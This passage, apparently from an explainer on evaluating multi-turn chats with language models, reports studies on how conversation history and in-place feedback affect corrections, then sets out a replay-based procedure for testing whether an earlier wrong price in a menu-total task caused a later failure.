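Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the history more directly, using logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid. At each turn, the model saw either the whole conversation or only the puzzle, its latest answer and the latest feedback. As with "Acknowledged", the effect of the old text was mixed. The full history helped all three models keep the cells that were already right, but it made two of them, Gemma and Llama, worse at correcting wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

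In a small study, 15 people who had published papers used both kinds of feedback to improve summaries of papers they knew. They rated in-place feedback better on every question, with the largest difference in how tiring they found each kind, and preferred having both. Some complained that ordinary feedback led the model to change parts they hadn't mentioned and undo earlier corrections.

The automatic tests used only open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, partly because most commercial services don't let users continue a reply from an edited point. With a commercial model, an evaluator can still correct a finished reply in the history and then send the next user message.

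### A diagnostic procedure

At turn 3 of the menu script, the user replaces dish 2 with one at half the price, and at turn 5 the user asks for the final total. Suppose the model answers 600 instead of the correct 480, and the transcript shows that its reply at turn 3 named a new dish but left the price at 6 instead of changing it to 3. The evaluator can then test whether that reply caused the failure.

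1. **Replay the conversation unchanged.** Keep the first three replies and have the model write the replies to turns 4 and 5 again, 20 times. If it usually answers 480, the original failure was mostly bad luck. Otherwise, this success rate is the baseline for the remaining steps.
2. **Put everything into one message.** Give the model the original menu and all the user's changes in a single prompt. If it still gets the total wrong, it probably can't do the task even without the conversation.
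3. **Correct the suspected mistake.** Change the price in the turn 3 reply from 6 to 3, leave the rest alone, and replay turns 4 and 5 another 20 times.
4. **Make an irrelevant edit.** Restore the wrong price, change a few words in the description of the dish, and replay again. If this helps as much as the correction did, the wrong price wasn't the cause.
5. **Try a neutral reply.** Replace the whole turn 3 reply with "Acknowledged". The model can still work out the right price from its first reply and the user's message. Replacing the first reply would delete all the prices, so it would be a useless test.

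Suppose the model gets the total right in 2 of 20 unchanged replays and in 10 of 20 replays with the corrected price. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 66. The wrong price clearly contributed to the failure, but the model still fails half the time without it. If its remaining wrong answers tend to be 720, the model has also missed the return to 40 guests.

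If the evaluator doesn't suspect a particular reply and tries changing each one in turn, one of them may appear to matter by chance. The evaluator should then repeat the change that seemed to matter most in fresh replays, alongside an equal number of unchanged replays, and count only those results. To estimate how often mistakes in the model's earlier replies cause failures, the evaluator needs to repeat the whole procedure on many scripts.

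The recorded messages at turns 4 and 5 still make sense after the correction because neither depends on the price. A real user might have noticed the wrong price at turn 3 and complained, and the model could then have recovered. To include such reactions, the evaluator can have a simulated user continue from turn 4 in both the corrected and unchanged versions, and report that comparison separately from the one with fixed messages.
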